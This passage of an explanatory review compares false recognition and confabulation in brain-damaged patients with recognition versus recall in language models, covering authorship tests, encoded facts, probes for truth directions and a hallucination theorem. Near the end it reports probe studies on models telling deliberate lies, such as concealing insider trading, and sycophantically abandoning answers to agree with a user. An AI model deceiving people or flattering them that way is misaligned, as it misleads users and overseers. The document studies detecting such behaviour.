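Only the 0.69 correlation was statistically significant. Nahum and colleagues had intrusion counts for 27 patients and questionnaire answers from 19. The link was limited to questions about personal experience and the patient's present situation, and it held only when these included questions about orientation, such as the date. For general facts, the correlation was 0.45 and not significant, though only five of the 19 patients gave any false answers of that kind. A measure of how well patients switched between tasks predicted false answers better (0.86). Once the researchers accounted for it, confusion between runs did not improve the prediction.

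A task without an old-or-new judgement also identified the patients who acted on their confabulations. Patients saw two faces and predicted which one would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several trials and then failed to appear, which meant the patient should switch to the other face. Patients who acted on their confabulations stuck with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Their recognition errors may therefore be one sign of a broader difficulty giving up an expectation when events contradict it. The woman who left to feed her little boy had the same difficulty, since nothing around her confirmed that he existed.

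### Signals in healthy brains

Researchers have also used the continuous recognition task to look for reality filtering in healthy people. Schnider reports that in the first run, electrical activity on the scalp differs between new and repeated pictures after about 400 to 600 milliseconds. In the second run, a picture's first appearance produces a distinct response earlier, at 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Simultaneous Reality Filtering and Encoding of Thoughts* describes this response as a positive signal over the front of the head that accompanies correct answers. It appears to come from the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. Brain scans of healthy people also show activity there during repeated runs, and the damage in patients who confuse reality overlaps most in the same area.

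Schnider infers from the timing that the brain decides whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises what the memory is. He proposes that when this filter fails, patients experience any passing thought as a fact about the present and may later remember it as a real event. This would explain why some patients remember living through events that they have only talked about.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, may help control the filter. Healthy people made more false positives on a very difficult version of the task when they took L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than when they took a drug that blocks dopamine. But the electrical signal accompanies correct rejections, and healthy people make too few mistakes on the standard task to reveal much about false recognition. The participants also only judged pictures, so the recordings cannot show whether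 the same signal is missing when someone makes up a memory in free recall.

### A rival explanation

The main rival to reality filtering is the strategic retrieval account, which Moscovitch and Melo developed in 1997 and Gilboa and colleagues extended in 2006. On this view, patients confabulate when a cue brings up a faulty memory and they fail to check it properly. Healthy people also retrieve wrong memories but reject most of them before speaking. Poor checking can cause confusion about time, but the account also covers errors unrelated to time.

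Nahum and colleagues summarise evidence from studies of confabulating patients. Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked for personal experiences and historical events, and the confabulating patients supplied more false details. In the study by Gilboa and colleagues, confabulating patients made more errors when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. A wrong detail in a fairy tale is hard to explain as a failure to notice that a memory belongs to the past. These patients also had trouble telling very similar items apart on a recognition test, and they did badly on Schnider's task. However, Gilboa and colleagues found that confusion between runs of that task was not a fully reliable predictor of spontaneous confabulation.

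Schnider replies that his own studies compared patients with equally severe amnesia. If a study mixes mild and severe cases, differences in memory loss could obscure the effect of reality filtering. He also cites electrical recordings from healthy people which suggest that the two kinds of test involve different processes. Reality filtering and recognising that a picture merely resembles an earlier one both produce a signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but the two signals have opposite polarity. Schnider accepts that both processes may contribute to confabulation in some patients.

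He acknowledges other limits of his task. Patients with extremely severe amnesia may remember so little of the first run that they have nothing to confuse with the second. One patient found the second run so suspicious that he rejected every picture, and he showed the usual confusion only after the researchers explained that correct recognitions would count too. The task sometimes predicted reality confusion poorly when researchers selected patients with a single disease, regardless of how severe their impairments were.

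The two accounts partly explain different behaviour. Reality filtering was designed to explain why a patient leaves the ward to attend an imaginary meeting. Schnider says it explains only a fairly small share of patients who give false answers to questions, and doesn't explain intrusions in word lists at all. Poor checking is the more natural explanation for a false detail in a story or a historical fact. The best evidence for reality filtering comes from following individual patients over time. Their confabulations and inappropriate acts stopped as they recovered the ability to do the second run. This doesn't prove that a failure of the filter caused the confabulations, since brain damage can affect several abilities that then recover together.

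### False recognition without confabulation

Schacter, Curran and colleagues (1996), in *False recognition and the right frontal lobe*, studied a patient with the opposite pattern to the woman with the suitcase. BG, a 66-year-old man, had had a stroke in the right frontal lobe. In one experiment, he and eight healthy people of similar age and education studied lists of common nouns. BG later called 50% of new words old, while the healthy participants averaged 17% and none exceeded 29%. He also claimed to specifically remember seeing 38% of the new words, compared with 5% for the others. Yet he had little trouble remembering his recent life, did not confabulate extensively in conversation, and showed no confabulation on two sets of questions designed to elicit it.

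BG correctly recognised 96% of the words he had rated for how much he liked them. His errors depended on whether a new item fitted the general type of thing he had studied. After seeing 13 pictures from a category such as clothing, he called 64% of new pictures from that category "old", compared with 9% for healthy people. But he made only one such error among 21 pictures of animals, a category he had not studied, so he was not simply guessing. Schacter and colleagues suggest that BG relied on a vague description of the study session, such as "I saw some clothes", and accepted whatever matched it.

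BG may also have needed less evidence than other people before saying "old". Curran, Schacter and colleagues (1997), in *False recognition after a right frontal lobe infarction*, found both this bias and a reduced ability to tell old items from new ones. A low threshold could raise false alarms on a list without making someone invent stories about the day. On a test that showed pairs of faces and asked which one he had seen before, BG got 25 out of 50, the score expected from guessing, though he scored a normal 44 with pairs of words. A low threshold cannot explain the face score, because a general willingness to say "old" does not help or harm anyone who must choose between two faces.

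BG's case shows that someone can make many recognition errors without clinical confabulation, but it is a weaker test of whether errors carry over between formats. The questions he answered without confabulating differed from the recognition tests in subject matter as well as format. He might have produced many false words if he had been asked to recall the same lists freely.

Delbecq-Derouesné, Beauvois and Shallice (1990) described a patient with preserved recall but impaired recognition. Schacter and colleagues add that the patient had frontal damage after a burst artery and wrongly recognised many new items with high confidence. This combination is hard to reconcile with the generate-and-recognise theory of recall, in which people check each candidate word before reporting it. A person who cannot reject wrong words on a recognition test should report wrong words in recall too, unless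 recall produces few wrong candidates or relies on some other check.

Single cases show that one ability can be impaired without the other, but not how often this happens. Larger studies would help, but most studies of patients with frontal damage have not compared recall and recognition in the same people (MacPherson, Turner and colleagues, 2016, *The Doors and People Test*). *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* did, in 39 such patients and 46 healthy people. Patients' recall problems were associated with lower scores for reasoning and for planning and control, but their recognition problems were not. This suggests that recall depends on abilities that a recognition test barely uses, although the study measured how well people remembered, not whether they confabulated.

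## Do language models recognise facts they cannot produce?

Researchers learned little about recall errors from the recognition errors of brain-damaged patients. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form without the first answer influencing the second. Models often choose correct answers that they almost never write themselves. How much stored knowledge this reveals depends on which wrong options were offered, and a correct choice only weakly predicts what the model will write without options.

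### Correcting for lucky guesses

A multiple-choice score includes some luck. Suppose a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score is c = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

p = (c − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on a test with four options per question becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. On a true/false test with equal numbers of true and false statements, the same score becomes 40%. Random guessing has an expected corrected score of zero.

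The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, so partial knowledge still raises the corrected score. A model that can always rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will score 50%, which corrects to 33%, even though it doesn't know any of the answers.

### The authors of 9,108 papers

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. The researchers used citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training data. The prompt required a list of names and didn't allow the model to decline, so a model that couldn't recall the authors had to invent some. For papers with one author, GPT-4o and two other models gave an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong.

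The recall score is the number of correct names divided by the number of different names in the true and generated lists combined. If Ito, Khan and Berg wrote a paper and the model answers Ito, Khan and Novak, it scores 2/4. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o had to pick the true list from four lists of the same length. The other three contained random authors from the same field. A harder version kept the true first author in every list and, in each false list, replaced one other name with someone who had worked with that author.

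| Citations | Recall score | Recognition, random authors | Recognition, one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.009 | 0.789 | 0.528 |
| 33–64 | 0.038 | 0.945 | 0.743 |
| 257–512 | 0.132 | 0.985 | 0.823 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.271 | 0.982 | 0.868 |
| 4,097 or more | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.945 |

Both recognition columns are corrected for chance. Before correction, GPT-4o picked the right author list for about 84% of the least-cited papers, though it could almost never name their authors. Zhong and colleagues compare the corrected scores with a chance level of 25%, but the correction sets chance to zero, so GPT-4o is further above chance than their comparison suggests.

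The random lists probably make recognition too easy. The true list is usually the only one whose members worked together, so GPT-4o might recognise a team without connecting it to the paper, or match one familiar name to the topic. The harder version reduces this problem, and recognition of the least-cited papers falls by a third. But if its three false lists replace names in different positions, the true list shares the most names with the others, and a model could pick it without knowing anything about the paper. Showing the lists without the title would show how much these cues help.

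GPT-4o evidently has some information linking obscure papers to their authors, but it may never have stored the full author lists. Choosing the right list from four takes at most two bits of information, far less than writing out several full names. The results therefore support a weaker claim than Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's failures mostly reflect trouble retrieving what it knows.

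### Facts that models store but do not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure storage separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave 13 models a test called WikiProfile, which has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if, given the text that precedes it in Wikipedia, the model can complete the original sentence or answer a question about the fact. It "knows" the fact if it can answer four questions without that text. Two follow Wikipedia's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question eight times and passes that question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

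GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering directly, but 11–12% when they wrote out their reasoning first. Larger size helped models encode facts more than it helped them recall those facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had encoded.

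Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts, but as known only if it succeeds in all four. If a model had an independent 92% chance of passing each question, it would encode more than 99% of facts but fail to know 28% of them. But the definitions cannot explain why some kinds of fact are harder to recall than others. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

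The encoding test still measures recall, though with a very strong cue, because the model has to write the answer. WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions test recognition more directly. Without options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. With options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. Another possibility is that the options turn the reversed question back into a direct one, because once "Oasis" is listed, the model can start from the band and check whether the club fits.

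Models trained to use thinking recovered, with its help, 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model reach stored facts. It may also let the model write down candidates and then recognise the right one, much as people do in generate-and-recognise theories of recall.

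### Judging comes before producing

Researchers rarely know how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) controlled this frequency by training eight open models on 150 invented facts, including a cure for a made-up disease. The training data included ten wordings of each fact but none of the test questions. In every model family, the models learned to judge whether a statement was true before they learned to produce the answer. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce answers collapsed, while the ability to judge statements declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

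A gap between recognition and recall can therefore be a stage in learning or forgetting. With enough training, the gap closed in most of the models, but not in Microsoft's smallest Phi-4 model. The loss that developers monitor during training did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Large commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the right answer half of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When a question proposed a score, the model accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Correcting the 84% average for guessing lowers it to 68%, which is still better than free recall but by a smaller margin.

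### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the point where recall fails. They asked 16 open models ordinary trivia questions, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

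The first token could help a model guess an answer it doesn't know, just as someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris on hearing that it begins with P. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. They tested each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, which could not begin a correct answer. They compared cases where the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities and had given the correct one little probability.

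The models readily followed both correct and wrong starts. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, changed its original answer on 74% of questions when given the correct start and 78% when given the wrong one. But the four models in this test continued the correct start with more confidence than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They had some information about the right answer beyond its type and likely first token, though the advantage was modest.

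This recognition was also hard to use without knowing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the correct one. When the researchers had it try 36 possible first characters, it produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions. But choosing among the candidates by the model's confidence improved accuracy only slightly, so finding the right start among many is much harder than recognising it in a matched pair.

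### Judging answers that a model rarely gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared production and judgement across many candidate answers. They took three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model produced 1,000 sampled answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it had not come up. For each question, they measured knowledge as

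K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs).

One way to score an answer is the probability that the model would generate it. Another is to show the model the answer, ask whether it is correct and record the probability of the reply "True". Gemma 2 9B gave these scores when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine:

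| Answer | Status | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 |

The first score orders three of the eight right-wrong pairs correctly and the second, the judgement score, orders five, so K rises from 0.375 to 0.625. The judgement score also did better on average in all three models and for all four kinds of question. But Gemma gave "BMW Group" the same high score as "Volvo Buses", so it would have judged both true if asked about each separately. A model can thus recognise an answer it almost never produces and also falsely recognise a wrong answer to the same question.

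The best-known result of *Inside-Out* comes from a probe that reads the models' hidden states. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the models' own verdicts, but the researchers had to train the probe to extract that knowledge.

### Remembering the prompt

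The studies so far test knowledge stored in a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Word-list experiments test how a model uses a list in its prompt, which it can still access while answering. Some models reproduce such lists almost perfectly yet make mistakes when asked which words were on them. Recall has an unusual advantage here because the model can copy the list, while recognition requires it to compare a candidate word with the list and judge whether it was there. Larger models tend to resist the related but missing words that fool people in DRM experiments. Neither result shows whether a model can recall facts it learned in training.

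Two larger studies asked questions in both formats but gave the models access to the relevant material. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, tested models on recordings of ten minutes to more than two hours, using 1,080 questions that were each asked with and without four answer options. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about that day's news with web search switched on. In a comparison limited to English questions from the BBC's US and Canadian service, multiple-choice accuracy was 51–61% without search and 89–97% with it. An error in either study may mean that the model missed something in the recording or opened the wrong web page, rather than that it failed to recall a stored fact.

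### Does a choice predict the free answer?

Average scores may not show how well the two formats agree on individual questions. Huang and colleagues compared the formats question by question for five commercial models. They graded free answers from 0 to 100% against a list of required points, including when some events happened in the recording. Free answers averaged 53.8% on questions that a model had answered correctly in multiple-choice form, and 34.1% on the others.

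The AUROC was 0.65 overall and ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the five models. Here, AUROC is the chance that a model's free answer is better on a question where it chose correctly than on one where it chose wrongly. A right choice therefore makes a good free answer more likely, but far from certain.

The researchers also counted free answers of at least 80% as passes and those of at most 20% as failures. About 39% of cases fell in between.

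| | Free answer passes | Free answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong choice | 6% | 15% |

Among these clear cases, models gave a good free answer just over half the time when they chose the right option, and 29% of the time when they chose a wrong one. One question was about when the first customer began to speak in a recording. All five models chose 08:12 from the list, but none gave that time without the list, and two quoted the customer's opening words while giving the wrong time. Much of the disagreement comes from questions about timing, so the AUROC might be higher on a test where every answer was a name.

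Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots a single day's questions in both formats, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots scored 86.9% with five options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the free answers. Correcting for guesses lowers the first figure to 83.6%, so luck explains only a small part of the gap. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

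That agreement between rankings is little evidence about single questions. However, the totals, including a free-answer score of 71.1%, do imply that between 67% and 82% of right choices came with a right free answer. They set no such limits for wrong choices, because the scores would be the same whether all or none of those came with right free answers.

In the authorship test, a right choice was an even poorer guide to whether the model could produce the names itself. GPT-4o's recall score was below one half for 8,342 papers, yet it chose the right list for 7,834 of them. Even if it also chose correctly for all 766 papers with higher recall scores, fewer than one in ten right choices would have come with a mostly correct list of names. Its choices were nearly always right, so they could hardly help to predict the few papers for which its free answer was mostly correct.

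### When the options mislead

Seeing answer options can also lead a model to make a mistake. In 6% of the cases in the LongAudioSpan table, a model gave a good free answer but chose the wrong option. On one summary question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic, incorrect option when they saw the list. A detector that treated the wrong choice as evidence of ignorance would have wrongly flagged those four free answers.

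Davidson and colleagues produced a related error by changing facts that models had already learned. After training on a new answer, the models produced it instead of the old one, but they accepted both as true when asked to judge each separately. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

Models have similar trouble with real facts that change frequently. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash judged claims about which song had held a given place in the American music charts in a particular week. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Having read something close to the false claim probably misled them, much as familiar names misled the students in the false fame experiments. A model may therefore accept an outdated answer that it would no longer write.

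### A theorem about judging and generating

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model's errors in generation cannot fall far below a limit set by errors in judgement. Let V be the set of valid answers and E the set of plausible wrong ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. In its simplest form, for training data with no errors, the theorem states that

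generation error ≥ 2 × judgement error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Generation error is the probability that the model produces an answer from E. Judgement error comes from an imaginary test in which half the answers are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are drawn uniformly from E. An answer is classified as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to all answers above this threshold.

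Suppose a composer could plausibly have come from any of 100 towns, of which one is right. Then |V| = 1, |E| = 99 and the threshold is 1/99, or about 1.01%. A model with no information about the composer's origins gives each town 1%. No town exceeds the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. Its judgement error is 0.5 because it wrongly rejects the valid answers, which make up half of the test. With no answers above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/99, or about 98.99%, and the model's actual error rate is 99%.

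Suppose the model gives the right town a probability of 60% and each of four wrong towns 10%. The judge accepts the right town and only 4 of the 99 wrong ones, so its error is half of 4/99, or about 2%. The model and the training distribution both put all their probability on the five accepted towns, so δ is again zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is 4/99 − 1/99, or about 3%, but its actual error rate is 40%. The theorem shows that poor judgement forces a calibrated model to make errors, but it allows a model with good judgement to make many too, so it is compatible with the large gaps between recognition and recall in the experiments.

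The theorem also does not connect a wrong verdict on one question with an invented answer to the same question. With many questions, both error rates are averages over all of them, so a model could misjudge some questions and generate errors mostly on others. The theorem's judge is calculated from the model's generation probabilities rather than taken from its reply when someone asks whether an answer is true, and *Inside-Out* shows that the two can rank answers differently. The imaginary test draws wrong answers from the whole set with equal probability, while a multiple-choice test often uses the few most tempting ones.

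The theorem doesn't prove that confabulation is unavoidable either. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no factual errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's probabilities differ so much from those of the training text that δ is large and the bound falls below zero. Models trained further to act as assistants may also be poorly calibrated, which would weaken the bound for the chatbots people use.

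## What internal signals accompany a wrong choice or a false statement?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to settle on an option and find the letter that goes with it. Its hidden state just before the answer can therefore contain information about the letter as well as about the facts. A detector that relied on the letter would be useless on free text, which has no option letters.

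### From options to a letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) traced these steps in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into a later token's hidden state, do much of the processing. Heads called content gatherers carry information from the text of the correct option to the last token of the prompt. Correct letter heads use that information to find the matching label and raise that letter's score. Some other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the right answer is.

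A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla seems to fail to match answers to their letters. It chose the right letter for 26% of MMLU questions, about what guessing would give, but scored 32% when the researchers used the probability it gave to the text of each answer instead. The full-size model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated this skill, known as symbol binding, with questions that give the answer away. For example, the model is told that corn is yellow and then has to choose corn's colour from four lettered options. Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from near-chance to near-100% accuracy on this task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it was still doing poorly on harder benchmarks.

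To find where the finished model chooses a letter, the researchers ran it on two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions, then copied the last token's hidden state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying it at layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the answer. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model at first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct labels only at layer 29.

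*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separated the choice of an option from the choice of a letter. The researchers fitted probes on school science questions in small Llama and Qwen models, then shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, so that the third option might be labelled A. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the chosen option but no longer its letter. Just before the answer, in the late layers, they could identify the letter but not the position. The models apparently picked an option as soon as they had read the list and attached the letter later.

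Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose it. In the middle and late layers, this probe ranked the options perfectly on a colour-copying task outside its training data. But its training labels were the model's own choices, so it measures which option the model prefers, even when the model is confidently wrong.

A probe can appear to detect errors when it only detects the answer's letter. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It picks A 40 times and is right 20 times, and it picks other letters 60 times and is right 48 times. A probe that flags every A as an error would have an AUROC of about 0.67 for detecting errors, solely because this model overuses A. Comparing right and wrong answers that have the same letter would bring its AUROC down to 0.5.

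### The simplest truth direction

When a model merely reads a statement, it has no letter to choose. The same subtraction of average hidden states, μ, that separates right from wrong answers gives a truth direction for statements:

v = μ(true) − μ(false).

A new statement with hidden state h gets the score v · h, and a higher score means "more likely true". To see why this is a natural choice, take any direction u of length 1. True statements have an average score of u · μ(true) and false ones u · μ(false), so the gap between them is

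u · v = |v| cos θ,

where |v| is the length of v and θ is the angle between u and v. The gap is largest when the angle is zero, so no other direction puts the two averages further apart.

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands:

| Statement | Status | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) | 14 |
| Oslo is in Norway | true | (1, 1) | 6 |
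| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −1) | −6 |
| Oslo is in Peru | false | (−1, −3) | −14 |

The averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so v = (2, 4). "Paris is in France" scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14. The point halfway between the averages scores 0, so a positive score means "true", and v classifies all four statements correctly. It gives the second number twice the weight of the first because the averages differ twice as much there, whether or not that number is related to truth.

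The recipe also doesn't account for how much the scores vary within each class, as a trained probe does. This may matter little in practice. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed such directions from the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. When used to choose among candidate answers, the directions came within about two percentage points of probes fitted to the same examples.

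### Layers and tokens

Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the final token can draw on the whole statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to that state in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For simple statements about which country a city is in, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. The signal appeared much later for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. True and false sums with two or three operations were still heavily intermixed at layer 25.

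Armstrong and colleagues got the best results from layers between 56% and 70% of the way through five small models. When a model writes an answer, signals of truthfulness seem to be strongest in the exact words of the answer, such as "Ghent" in a sentence about Odalys Ferrenbach's birthplace. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that found the signals concentrated in those tokens.

Most of this evidence concerns text that a researcher wrote and the model only read. A signal that such a statement is false may differ from a signal that the model's own answer is wrong, and Poulis and colleagues treat research on the two separately.

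### When hidden states do better than the choice

Sometimes a probe can find the right option in the hidden state even though the model picks a wrong one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) measured how often this happens. It fitted two probes at the last token before the answer. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will pick. The paper then adjusted the hidden states to align the model's choices with the knowledge probe's predictions. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, with the adjustment made at a single layer.

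| Benchmark | Subject | Model's choice | Knowledge probe | Choice after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 56.7% | 76.3% | 67.8% |
| BBQ-Age | Stereotypes about age | 59.9% | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| BBQ-Religion | Stereotypes about religion | 67.6% | 78.1% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 32.6% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

The adjustment is easiest to see for one option. Let w be the weights of the prediction probe, p = w · h its score and k the knowledge probe's score, leaving out the constants. The method replaces h with

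h′ = h + w (k − p) / (w · w).

The new prediction score is w · h′ = p + (k − p) = k, the same as the knowledge score, and the components at right angles to w don't change. The full method does this for all the options at once. Adjusting six layers instead of one raised accuracy on TruthfulQA to 73.5%.

On most tests of factual knowledge, the knowledge probe did about as well as Llama's own choices. It beat them by 0.2 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by the same margin on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. It did slightly worse than the model on the social science part of MMLU, but beat it by 3.4 points on the humanities part.

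The larger gaps may not all reflect hidden knowledge. About half of the BBQ questions do not give enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option 13–27% of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe fitted to answers from the same benchmark can do better just by learning that "undetermined" is often correct, without any knowledge about a particular question.

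Armstrong and colleagues' results show the same division when compared with a model's lettered answers. Their direction is more accurate than the model's own choices on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) but much less accurate on science questions (ARC-Challenge). In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing answers with the direction gave 80.4% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 59.0% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 29% and 46% when answers were ranked by the probability of their text. In Park and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 56.7% and 85.0% by picking a letter. The two studies used slightly different sets of options, but this is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

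The current version of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models. It confirms that the direction does worse than the model's own lettered answers on knowledge benchmarks. This need not contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who found hidden knowledge when models had to produce answers themselves. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among the options, so the model's choice may already use most of what a probe could extract.

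A hidden state can also show that a model is unsure without showing which option is right. So even if a knowledge probe is no better than the model at choosing answers, it may still be possible to build a useful detector of wrong choices.

### One truth signal or several?

If models represent truth along a single direction, a probe fitted on one kind of statement should work on any other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as Frodo carrying the ring to Mordor) and descriptions of right or wrong conduct. Probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the other four. They also worked on most tests that used the model's own responses, though those tests contain deliberate lies, such as concealing insider trading, rather than confabulations.

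Some signals of failure also carry over between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that distinguish written reasoning that recovers the right answer from reasoning that fails. Probes fitted on one of 25 tasks scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUROC was a modest 0.71 between tasks that needed the same type of reasoning and 0.65 between tasks that did not. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) selected neurons that predict hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B. The neurons selected on three question sets overlapped only partly, but the probes built from each set's neurons transferred to both of the other sets.

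The same probes can fail when the reason for the falsehood changes. Ying and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a message from a supposed expert favouring one option. They counted an answer as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. Probes fitted on the five kinds of statement detected these lies with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The test also switches from statements to multiple choice, so the model's motive may not be the only cause. But the change in format cannot fully explain the result, because the AUROC was 0.74 before the model was trained as a chat assistant.

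In another test, each statement followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The user would then expect falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. On these items, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for this reversed kind of honesty should have one near 1. The probes fitted on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they measured neither reliably. A probe fitted on the reversed items scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This below-chance score means that the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed, because its training labels counted true statements as lies.

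Small changes to the task can also alter the direction. Poulis and colleagues tested the same statements alone and preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, the directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles. A probe fitted on statements about two listed cities scored 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe fitted on the five-city statements, which were harder, reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained a signal that the first probe did not detect.

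Different benchmarks can give different directions as well. Armstrong and colleagues initially found that directions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another in most of their five models. With 12 models, they later found that directions from knowledge benchmarks agree with one another and only the TruthfulQA direction differs. Confidence may also have a separate direction. *Not One Belief* reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction for accuracy almost at right angles to the one for the confidence a model states in words.

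### How a probe can miss a shared direction

Probes can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists, as happens with negation. Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both plain and negated statements.

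Negated statements can produce the same failure in the two-number example. Suppose that the first number depends on whether the whole statement is true, while the second ignores the word "not" and depends only on whether the city is in the country named:

| Statement | Status | Hidden state | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −1) | −2 | 2 |
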